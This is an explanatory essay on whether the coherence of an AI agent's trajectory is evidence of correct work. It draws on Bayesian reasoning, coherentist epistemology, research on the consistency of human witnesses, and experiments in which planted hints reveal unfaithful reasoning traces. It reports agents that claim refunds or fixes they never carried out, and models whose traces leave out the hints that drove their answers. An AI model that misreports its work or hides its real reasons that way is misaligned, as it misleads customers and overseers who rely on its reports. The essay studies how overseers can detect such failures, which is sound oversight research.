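# How much an AI agent's internal coherence should reassure its overseers

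## What coherence means for an agent's trajectory

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, a code interpreter or a company's order database. Unlike a simple chatbot, which returns one answer to one question, an agent looks something up, reads the result, chooses its next action, and repeats this until it stops and reports. Companies use agents to write software, browse the web and deal with customers.

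An agent's trajectory is the record of a run, including the goal, the reasoning at each step, each tool call and its result, and the final report. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps between the goal and the final report as a loop in which the model writes some text, the text triggers a tool call, and the result or error message feeds into the next step. A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before an answer or an action. An overseer is the person or AI system that decides whether to accept the agent's work. An AI judge is a language model that assesses another model's reasoning or trajectory.

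An agent's trajectory is coherent when its parts don't contradict each other and each step follows on from the last. Many overseers find this reassuring. How much it should reassure them depends on how closely coherence correlates with validity, faithfulness and correctness, which are easily confused with it.

### A refund that does not exist

In an invented example, a customer asks an AI customer-service agent to refund a $60 kettle. The agent writes that it needs the order details, looks up the order, and finds that the kettle arrived 12 days ago. It writes that it should check the rules, opens the policy page, and finds that customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. It notes that 12 is less than 30, so she qualifies. It then reports "Refund processed," but there is no refund in the database.

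The steps in this trajectory don't contradict one another, so a quick reader would find it orderly, but the agent reports a refund without ever having called a refund tool. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade written reasoning, treats a step as incoherent if the earlier steps do not supply what it presupposes. By that definition, the agent's last line, which reports the refund, is incoherent.

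But suppose the agent did call a refund tool and got back the message "refund issued", while a fault in the payment system kept the refund from reaching the database. Even the strict reader would then find nothing incoherent in the trajectory, although the customer still hasn't received the refund.

Agents that process refunds are already on sale, as PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports, and similar failures have occurred in tests. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that announced a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the database had no record of one. Advani calls this false success, meaning that the agent reports a task as done when the environment state (the actual condition of the files, databases or applications it worked on) shows otherwise. In a retail test described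 in *GAUGE* (2026), a simulated customer asked an agent to change all pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, v-neck shirt. The agent made 12 of 13 tool calls correctly and reported that both changes had gone through, but it had left one of the orders unchanged. The customer left satisfied, and a human panel rated that satisfaction 5.5 out of 7.

### Validity, faithfulness and correctness

A trajectory is valid if each step follows from true premises or from the evidence. Reasoning can read smoothly without being valid. In one school arithmetic problem, 40% of 200 students like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both, and the task is to find how many like at least one. One solution adds the 80 students who like basketball to the 60 who like chess to get 140. Each calculation is correct, but the sum double-counts the 40 students who like both, so the answer is 80 + 60 − 40 = 100.

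The problem comes from *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to show an AI judge what a reasoning error looks like. The paper counts a solution as coherent only if it has none of the errors on a list. Applying the wrong rule is on that list, so the 140 solution would count as incoherent. It is still coherent in the everyday sense, because its parts fit together without contradiction.

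Researchers also disagree about whether validity guarantees coherence. Samineni and colleagues hold that it does, but that coherence does not guarantee validity. Lee and Hockenmaier hold that a valid step can be incoherent, because deleting one line from a sound proof makes the next seem to come from nowhere, even though it still follows from what the reader already knows. They add that coherence is partly a matter of taste, since annotators have differed over whether an obvious intermediate step must be stated. A published coherence score therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors were counted.

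A false premise can spoil validity just as a bad step can. If the refund agent had opened last year's policy page, and the current limit were ten days, each step of its reasoning would still follow from the one before, but the reasoning would start from the wrong limit.

Correctness concerns the outcome, meaning whether the answer is true or the agent did the task as required. In the version with the payment fault, the agent reasoned validly from the evidence it had, but the outcome was still wrong. Invalid reasoning can also lead to a correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, where invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics. The figure is for 2024 models, but it is too high to treat a correct answer as proof of valid reasoning.

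A trace is faithful if it reports what led the model to its answer or action. The refund agent might approve the kettle refund because the customer threatened a bad review, but write only about the 30-day rule. If the money arrives, the trajectory is coherent, valid and correct, but unfaithful. In the reverse case, the agent relies on last year's policy page and says so, which makes its trace faithful but incorrect. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

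Researchers use "faithful" in different ways. Lee and Hockenmaier find that it most often means that a text agrees with the question and with earlier steps, which is closer to validity. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a report unfaithful if it contains false or unsupported claims about the agent's own actions and results. Neither use is about what caused the model's decision.

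### Four kinds of consistency

"The agent was consistent" can mean at least four things, which differ in how closely they relate to the state of the world.

An agent's trajectory is coherent when its steps are consistent with each other. In a refund task, for example, the order number in the lookup matches the one in the refund call, and no later step contradicts an earlier one.

An agent's reasoning and actions are consistent when it does what it has just written it will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared stated conclusions with executed actions and found that agents almost always carry out the decision they state. Larger gaps appeared when a program extracted the conclusion from free text, because agents often mention options that they go on to reject ("I could call here, but raising is stronger") and the program picked the wrong one. This consistency does not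 establish faithfulness, because an agent can do exactly what it announced and still have left out why.

Some measures of consistency compare several runs of an agent on the same task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take the share of runs that succeed, p, and score the consistency of the outcome as (2p − 1)². Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, as do five failures. Eight successes in ten give 0.36, and an even split gives 0. They also compare how often each type of action occurs in the runs and in what order. For questions with a single answer, the usual measure is self-consistency, the share of a model's repeated answers that agree with its most common one. A model that answers the students problem ten times and gives 140 eight times has a self-consistency of 80%, even though 140 is wrong.

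Consistency between the record and outside evidence is different in kind, because testing it requires looking at something the agent did not write. This is an external check, such as reading the database or running a proof checker. In the version where the tool returned "refund issued", only this comparison reveals that the kettle refund is missing.

An overseer who checks the database still needs to read the trajectory if "done as required" includes how the agent did the job. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents that handle bank cards, points out that the state of the database after a call doesn't reveal whether the agent gave away protected information or broke a rule on the way to the right result. Kirgis and colleagues give a similar case from programming, where an agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the fix from the project's history.

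### Who oversees agents, and what they can see

Overseeing AI systems involves auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* In 2025, the day-to-day overseers were mostly people. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners with 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

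Some of that work has since been automated. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The company reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests. In a trial it commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command, and 143 caught it. The testers were judging single commands, which are easier to read than a whole trajectory.

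A whole trajectory can be too long for people to read routinely from end to end. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run on a machine-learning research task in which the agents generated 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The main agent made about 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents.

Yang and colleagues observe that when developers hand off a task and come back later, they mostly read the agent's report, which becomes the main account of what it did. In their example, an agent was asked to repair a database that kept failing because of missing tables. It added code to create the tables and stated that they would now exist. When the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared, because the agent's routine was discarding every command it should have run. Without that restart, the user would have had a genuine code change and a confident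 explanation to go on.

An AI judge reads faster than a human reviewer but usually has no more evidence. In the standard arrangement described in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the judge receives a fixed packet of text and returns a verdict without seeing workspace files, database records or the results of running code. Adding more judges with the same packet does not supply that missing evidence. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement among judgments does not establish that they are right, because that requires comparing them with some ground truth.

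Overseers can also mistake good work for failure when the trajectory doesn't show the result. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a phone agent added the requested songs to a playing queue but never opened the queue screen. No screenshot showed the result, so AI judges wrongly marked the task as failed.

### Measures of a reader's performance

Suppose an overseer receives 100 refund trajectories, 80 sound and 20 faulty, and flags 10 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones.

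Recall is the share of the cases being looked for that the reader identifies, here 10 of 20, or 50%. Anthropic's testers identified 143 of 1,053, a recall of 13.6%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound work that the reader wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Neither figure means much alone, since an overseer who flags everything has perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 100%.

The base rate is the share of all trajectories that are faulty, in this case 20%. It affects how likely a flagged trajectory is to be faulty. Of the 18 flagged trajectories, 10 are faulty. If only 2 in every 100 were faulty, the same overseer would flag one faulty trajectory and about ten sound ones. A low base rate can also make a careless overseer look accurate. In the 9,876 customer-service runs that Advani collected, the final environment state matched the task in 8,146, so an overseer who accepted every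 run unread would have been right 82% of the time.

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a judge gives two faulty trajectories suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The faulty trajectory has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a faulty and a sound trajectory, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

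Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. Rabanser and colleagues write that 80% confidence should yield 80% success, so of ten trajectories that a judge calls sound with 80% confidence, about eight should be sound. A judge can rank trajectories perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it gives every sound trajectory a 99% chance of being sound and every faulty one 98%, its AUROC is 1, even though every trajectory it rates at 98% is faulty.

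### The question in exact form

How much more often is correct work coherent than wrong work? The answer is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable an observation is if the work is correct than if it is wrong:

likelihood ratio = P(coherent | correct) ÷ P(coherent | wrong)

If 90 of 100 correct trajectories are coherent, and so are 90 of 100 wrong ones, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and an overseer who finds coherence learns nothing about correctness. The rate among correct trajectories is fairly easy to estimate from work that turned out well. The rate among wrong ones is harder to estimate, because someone must first identify the wrong trajectories without relying on how they read, and coherent failures are the ones that an overseer with only the record is most likely to mistake for successes.

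## Theory and witness research: when consistent accounts are evidence of truth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In its odds form, it uses the likelihood ratio directly:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are the probability that the work is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong. The prior odds are the overseer's estimate before reading the trajectory, and the posterior odds are the estimate afterwards.

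### What a coherent trajectory is worth

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent gets 70% of its tasks right, and that 98% of its correct trajectories and 90% of its wrong ones are coherent. The prior odds that a trajectory is correct are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The likelihood ratio for coherence is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or 1.09, so the posterior odds are 2.54, which is a probability of about 72%. Reading a whole trajectory and finding it coherent should therefore raise an overseer's confidence that it is correct by only about two percentage points.

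Incoherence is better evidence than coherence. Only 2% of the correct trajectories are incoherent, against 10% of the wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2 and incoherence lowers the probability that a trajectory is correct to about 32%. But only 44 of 1,000 trajectories are incoherent, and they include just 30 of the 300 wrong ones.

If only 30% of the wrong trajectories were coherent, the likelihood ratio would be 0.98 ÷ 0.30, or 3.27, and seeing a coherent trajectory would raise the probability that it is correct to about 88%. The agent's success rate and the share of its correct trajectories that are coherent are the same in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from how often its wrong trajectories are coherent.

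An overseer who doesn't know that figure can still work out an upper limit. The trajectories that are both correct and coherent can't outnumber the correct ones, so:

P(correct | coherent) ≤ P(correct) ÷ P(coherent)

In the first version, 70% of trajectories are correct and 95.6% are coherent, so a coherent one has at most a 73% chance (70 ÷ 95.6) of being correct. Calculating this limit requires only the agent's overall success rate and the share of its trajectories that are coherent. When nearly all of an agent's trajectories are coherent, coherence can barely raise an overseer's confidence that a given one is correct.

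### Lewis, BonJour and the agreeing witnesses

A trajectory contains many statements, though, and a reader may feel that agreement among them must count for more than this. Philosophers have debated a similar intuition in discussing coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by their fit with other beliefs. An obvious difficulty for that view is that the statements in a well-made novel can fit together without being true.

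Much of the modern debate goes back to a 1946 passage by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to support the story. But a false witness could have told any of a great many stories, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one by chance.

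Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must be independent, because otherwise unreliable people could make a story seem likely to be true by agreeing on it beforehand. Each report must also have some credibility of its own, however slight. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, accepted the first condition and rejected the second. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only explanation, even if all of them are habitual liars.

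Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that Lewis was right, for the case of two witnesses who say the same thing. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, extended the proof to witnesses who make different claims that support each other. The simple case is enough to show how it works. Let A be the claim that both witnesses make, let E₁ and E₂ be their two reports, and let every probability lie strictly between 0 and 1. The proof has two assumptions:

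- Conditional independence: P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A), and P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).
- No individual credibility: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A).

The first assumption means that hearing the first witness doesn't help someone who already knows whether A is true predict what the second witness will say. The second assumption means that neither report alone changes the probability of A.

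A report that leaves the probability unchanged must have a likelihood ratio of 1. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the ratios of the two reports:

P(E₁, E₂ | A) ÷ P(E₁, E₂ | not-A) = 1 × 1 = 1

So P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A), and the agreement adds nothing, even with twenty such witnesses. But if each witness has a ratio of 1.5, ten independent witnesses who agree have a combined ratio of about 58. As Lewis thought, agreement amplifies the credibility that reports already have but can't create it.

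Agreement between independent witnesses is not evidence of truth if none of them has any individual credibility. Roche's *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* discusses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, in which every witness independently names Smith. A witness with no individual credibility is nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. If Smith is guilty, such a witness names Smith only when telling the truth, which has a probability of 1/10. If Smith is innocent, the witness must lie (9/10) and happen to pick Smith from the nine innocent suspects (1/9), which also comes to 1/10. The agreement is therefore equally probable whether or not Smith is guilty. Many people find this hard to accept because liars are unlikely to match by chance, but witnesses with no individual credibility are also unlikely to all tell the truth.

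A witness who is equally likely to lie or tell the truth can still provide evidence. This witness names Smith half the time if Smith is guilty but only one time in 18 if Smith is innocent, a ratio of 9. One report raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. Roche thinks BonJour had this sort of witness in mind, since BonJour seems to have counted a report as lacking credibility if it left the claim 50% likely to be true. If so, BonJour and Lewis may not have disagreed.

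### What independence requires

Witness reports can be correlated and still be conditionally independent. In Olsson's example, Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal, and Helen says that Robert has a gun. Hearing Peter's report makes Helen's less surprising, because criminals are more likely to have guns. The reports are therefore correlated, but they are still conditionally independent, provided that the facts about Robert are the only connection between them.

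The proof fails without this condition. Suppose each of two reports occurs half the time whether or not A is true, so neither alone is evidence about A. If A is true, they always occur together or not at all, and if A is false, they occur independently. The probability that both occur is then 0.5 if A is true and 0.25 if it is false, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. Lewis's definition of independence permits this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because it applied only when the claim is false.

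But if the two patterns are swapped, so that the reports move together when A is false, the ratio becomes 0.5 and agreement is evidence against A. Something like this could happen if an AI agent misreads its task at the start and every later step reflects that misreading, while an agent that reads the task correctly runs into the usual small problems.

By 2011, Huemer considered the 1997 refutation mistaken. Huemer now preferred to express independence as P(E₂ | E₁, A) > P(E₂ | E₁, not-A), and the lack of individual credibility as P(A | E₁, not-E₂) = P(A), which means that one report doesn't change the probability of A when the other is missing. Under these conditions, agreement can raise the probability of A. However, if the first report leaves the probability unchanged when the second is missing and raises it when the second is present, then the first report raises the probability on average.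 It therefore has some credibility for a listener who doesn't yet know whether there is a second. So Huemer's later position helps coherentists more than it helps an overseer, who still needs reports that are individually credible.

### Why a coherence score can't stand in for correctness

Two impossibility theorems show that, even when witnesses are independent and have some credibility, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

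One such measure divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is, so perfect agreement scores 1. An example of Olsson's shows a problem with this scoring. Two people watch a die roll, and both say it landed on one. At another roll, 99 of 100 witnesses say it landed on one, and the last says it landed on one or two. The first group gets the higher score, but most of us would have more confidence in the second.

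A different measure might handle the die correctly, so Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, sought a proof covering every measure that depends only on the statements' probabilities. They compared two sets of three statements, each statement coming from its own independent source. All the sources are equally reliable, and each set has a 5% chance of being entirely true before any source reports.

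| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three true, before the reports | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All three true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 10 each | 61% | 65% |
| All three true, after reports with a likelihood ratio of 2 each | 17% | 15% |

The last two rows come from Bayes' rule. Each false statement requires a source to have made a false report, so the calculation divides a possibility's weight by the likelihood ratio once for each false statement in it. For Set 1 and a ratio of 10, this gives 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.001 + 0.00055), or 61%. With reliable sources, the only serious rival to "all true" is "one false", which has more weight in Set 1 than in Set 2. "Two false" also matters when sources are weak, and it has a large weight in Set 2.

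So which set is more likely to be true depends on how reliable the sources are. A coherence measure that looks only at the statements ranks the two sets the same way however reliable the sources are, and whichever set it puts first, the ranking is wrong at some level of reliability. Bovens and Hartmann also show that the problem disappears for sets of only two statements if the prior probability is the same. They suspect that their weakest assumption is that we can always rank two sets by coherence.

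Olsson's second theorem, published in 2005, needs only two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. It assumes that the listener is unsure how reliable they are and revises that opinion as reports come in. It also lets the prior probability of the claim vary. For any measure of coherence that gives different scores to different cases of agreement, Olsson constructs a pair of cases in which the reports with the higher score are less likely to be true. A simpler example from Olsson's 2002 paper suggests how prior probability can produce this result. Two witnesses who independently say that a dog died of witchcraft agree better than two who say cancer and pneumonia, but it's still more likely that the dog had both illnesses than that witchcraft killed it.

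Defenders of coherence have replied in several ways. Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, argue that coherentists can deflect both results, for instance by disputing what "other things being equal" should cover and holding more fixed in the comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the danger is that if enough is held fixed, coherence leads to truth by definition. Gregory Wheeler questions the independence assumption and suggests that coherence may be a sign of reliable sources instead. This holds in some standard cases, but Stefan Schubert has proved that no measure of coherence guarantees it in general. Huemer also rejects the standard account of independence. Roche has shown that assuming a set is coherent raises the probability of each statement in it, though perhaps only a little.

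Staffan Angere's computer simulations may be the most encouraging reply for an overseer. Nearly all the established coherence measures gave the higher score to the more probable set in most cases, so coherence can be a reasonable rule of thumb. But none of these replies provides a way to turn a coherence score into a probability of correctness without knowing how reliable the sources are and how they depend on each other.

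### When one report copies another

Suppose an overseer has two reports that a refund went through. Each report appears in 80% of cases where the refund went through and 20% of cases where it didn't, so each has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, their combined ratio is 16.

Suppose that the second reporter copies the first reporter half the time and checks independently the other half. If the refund exists, the probability of two positive reports is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 0.72. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.12. The ratio is now 6. If the second reporter always copies, the ratio is 4, the same as for one report.

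With prior odds of 70 to 30, an overseer should be 97% confident in the first case, 93% in the second and 90% in the third. The reports look identical in all three cases, so the overseer can't tell from reading them which figure is right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to become more confident when their evidence agrees, even if it agrees because it is redundant.

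The general rule is that the first report counts in full and the second counts for what it adds once the first is known:

combined ratio = ratio of E₁ × [P(E₂ | E₁, A) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)]

For the reporter who copies half the time, the second factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, instead of 4. For a reporter who always copies, it is 1, however many copies there are. Olsson notes that the philosopher Alvin Goldman had already reached this conclusion about witnesses who repeat each other's statements.

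Tool results are the parts of a trajectory that come closest to independent witnesses. When the refund agent looks up the kettle order, the delivery date returned depends on what the database holds, regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand. The agent's own sentences are less independent because the model generates each one based on the earlier text. Once it has written that the customer qualifies, its later sentences will probably agree, whether or not she does. The second factor is then close to 1, so a final report that restates the point adds very little evidence.

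This division isn't clean, because the agent decides which tools to call and what inputs to give them. If it looks up the wrong customer, it will get an accurate answer about the wrong customer. When it runs a test it wrote or reads back a file it saved, the result partly reflects its own work. Tool results can also depend on each other. If a payment system wrongly returned "refund issued", its confirmation email would repeat the mistake. The bank's ledger would be a better check, since it could contradict the payment system. A second answer from the same model is also doubtful corroboration, because a model's samples can share mistakes.

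An explanation that makes an account more coherent may not make it more likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, who says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl, who says that Tweety can't fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. The three claims are more coherent than the original two, but they can't be more probable. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued from examples like this that coherence does not lead to truth. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that Rick's report is also evidence, so the three claims given all three reports may be more probable than the original two given only the first two reports.

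That reply depends on Rick being a separate source. If a refund tool returns an error and the agent writes that the error was only a display problem, the trajectory becomes more coherent, but the only support for the new claim is the agent's own statement.

### Are truthful people more consistent than liars?

Experiments on human suspects and witnesses can test these ideas because the researchers know who is lying. Professionals tend to expect truthful people to be more consistent than liars from one statement to the next. In *Arresting the Beliefs of Police Officers, Prosecutors and Judges*, Strömwall and Granhag (2003) surveyed 104 police officers, 158 prosecutors and 251 judges, and found that all three groups held this belief. Hudson, Vrij and colleagues report in *The devil is in the detail* that 82% of the police officers held it.

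People who rely on consistency may disagree about whether an account is consistent. In an experiment from 2000, Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall showed 125 people videos of the same suspect in three separate interrogations. Of the 78 viewers who gave consistency as a reason for their verdict, 38 thought the statements were consistent and 40 thought the opposite.

Liars don't reliably contradict themselves either. In *The devil is in the detail*, 87 truthful participants watched a nature documentary, while 73 liars pretended to steal a USB stick and read a one-page summary of the film to use as an alibi. Both groups then described the documentary twice, with a short break in between. Contradictions were too rare to analyse, and the liars repeated and left out about as many details as the truthful participants did. The truthful group added more new details the second time, which made the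 liars slightly more consistent overall.

Granhag and Strömwall had proposed an explanation for results like this in 1999. Liars who want to be believed try to repeat what they said last time, while truthful people try to remember the event again and recall slightly different details each time. In *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent*, Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues later interviewed people about their plans and again found that liars were about as consistent as truthful people, even on questions the researchers expected to be surprising. The surprise may have worn off, though, since every interview used the same questions.

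Unsurprisingly, readers who go by consistency do badly. In *Veracity is in the eye of the beholder*, Hudson, Vrij and colleagues (2020) had 285 people read pairs of statements that the same person had given a week apart. The readers were more likely to believe statements they rated as consistent, but their verdicts were right only 50.88% of the time. They believed 65.6% of the true statements. With equal numbers of true and false statements, that implies they also believed about 64% of the lies, so their belief had a likelihood ratio of about 1.03. However, their overall ratings of consistency did predict which statements were true, although their ratings of repetitions, omissions, additions and contradictions did not. They may have noticed a real difference between true and false statements but failed to use it in their verdicts.

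More statements may not help either. In a study by Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003), ten truthful pairs and ten lying pairs of suspects were questioned twice about an alibi, and 120 students judged who was lying. Students who saw many statements did no better than those who saw few. They most often justified their verdicts by the consistency within a pair, but that cue, like the others they used, had little diagnostic value.

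### Four types of consistency, and an exception

Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag (2013), in *The inconsistent suspect*, reviewed this research under four headings: consistency within one statement, between statements by the same person, among members of a group, and between a statement and the evidence. For AI agents, the rough counterparts are consistency within a trajectory, between repeated runs, among several agents, and between an agent's report and the state of its environment.

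More recent figures support the doubts about the first two types. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* pools 257 effect sizes from 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. Within single statements, liars were slightly more inconsistent than truth-tellers, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, mostly because of rare contradictions. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. This difference is uncertain, since the data were only 1.9 times as probable if there was a real difference as if there was none. Between statements, the results strongly favoured no difference.

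But consistency can be informative if the interviewer makes it hard to fake. Masip, Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews*, used transcripts from an experiment with 24 innocent suspects and 24 guilty ones, who claimed to have done the innocent group's activities. The interviewer demanded quick answers and asked about both the main events and minor details, such as the number of chairs in a room. A week later, the suspects had a surprise second interview with the same questions.

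Statistical software that used only consistency classified 69% of the suspects correctly. It judged 71% of the truthful suspects and 33% of the liars to be truthful, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Classification based on evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", was 87% accurate. A suspect who says "I don't remember" in both interviews is perfectly consistent, so the researchers also tried a combined score that gave no credit for repeated evasions. That score classified 94% correctly, with a likelihood ratio of about 12.

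Masip and colleagues then gave the transcripts to 475 students and 142 police officers, some of whom had instructions about what to count.

| What readers used | Students: correct verdicts | Police officers: correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 65% | 60% |
| Their own judgment, without instructions | 76% | 77% |
| Evasive answers | 87% | 85% |
| Consistency and evasive answers combined | 88% | 93% |
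| A sheet with the correct answers | 99% | 99% |

The instructed readers used cutoffs that came from the same 48 suspects they were judging, so their accuracy might be lower with new suspects. This doesn't apply to the uninstructed readers, who were still far more accurate than the original interviewers, who managed 54% in person. Readers who counted only consistency did worst, and those who could compare the answers with the facts were almost never wrong.

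The contrast with the earlier studies fits the theory. Liars who could prepare and repeat a story could be as consistent as truthful people, and the likelihood ratio stayed near 1. Time pressure, minor questions and an unexpected second interview made consistency harder for liars than for people who had been there. *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a doctoral thesis, similarly found that liars try to stay consistent unless the interviewer uses special techniques. When liars adapt to the questioning, they may maintain one type of consistency at the expense of another, so the thesis advises investigators to consider all the types together.

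An overseer can't simply copy Masip's method for AI agents, because it relied partly on a week of forgetting, and an agent that can still see its trajectory can look up what it wrote before. A closer equivalent would be to withhold the earlier record and question the agent about small details of the job, while letting it inspect the files or database again. Even then, a mistaken agent may not behave like a lying suspect, because it has no false story to remember and may make the same honest mistake each time it looks.

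## Intervention experiments: whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

A faithful trace and an unfaithful one can be identical word for word. An overseer who reads "the kettle arrived 12 days ago, so the customer qualifies" can't tell from the text whether that is why the agent approved the refund. Researchers test this by changing one thing in the model's input or written reasoning and checking whether the answer and the explanation change together.

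### Planting a hint

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to C, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the answer is now C, the hint probably caused the change, because nothing else in the prompt is different.
4. The researcher reads the trace to see whether it mentions the hint.

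The disclosure rate is the share of changed answers whose traces mention the hint. If the hint changed the answer to C, a trace that gives only chemical reasons for C is unfaithful, even if C is right and the chemistry is sound.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models worked examples with a biasing feature, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The models' answers shifted towards the pattern, but their reasoning didn't mention it. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, reworded it or inserted mistakes, and then checked whether the final answer changed. If an answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, it can't have depended much on that reasoning. They found that how much answers depended on the reasoning varied a great deal from task to task.

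In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint design to reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

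Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, about 29% of the total. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to the user's opinion (53.9%).

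These rates determine what an overseer can learn from a trace that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose hints change 29 of every 100 answers, and traces never mention a hint that had no effect. With the 39.7% model, 88 of the 100 traces wouldn't mention the hint, and the hint would have changed the answer in about 17 of those, or 20%. With the 89.9% model, it would have changed the answer in 3 of 74, or 4%. The lack of a mention is therefore fairly good evidence that the hint had no effect on the second model, but poor evidence for the first, and an overseer can't tell from a trace alone which kind of model wrote it.

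The rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young used three automated methods to classify the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

It also matters which text the overseer sees. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer will leave out most of what a long trace contains anyway. Either way, an overseer with only the final report is worse off, and many are in that position. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

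*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted hints in the reasoning itself, inserting thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" as if the model had written them. The thoughts changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations of those answers mostly didn't mention the thoughts. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed a plausible thought only 35.3% of the time and an extreme one 5.1% of the time. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the rates were 14.2% and 1.0%.

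### Yes to both, or no to both

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) avoids the possible objection that real users seldom plant hints. The researchers asked ordinary factual questions in both directions: "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" They discarded pairs for which the same answer to both could be reasonable.

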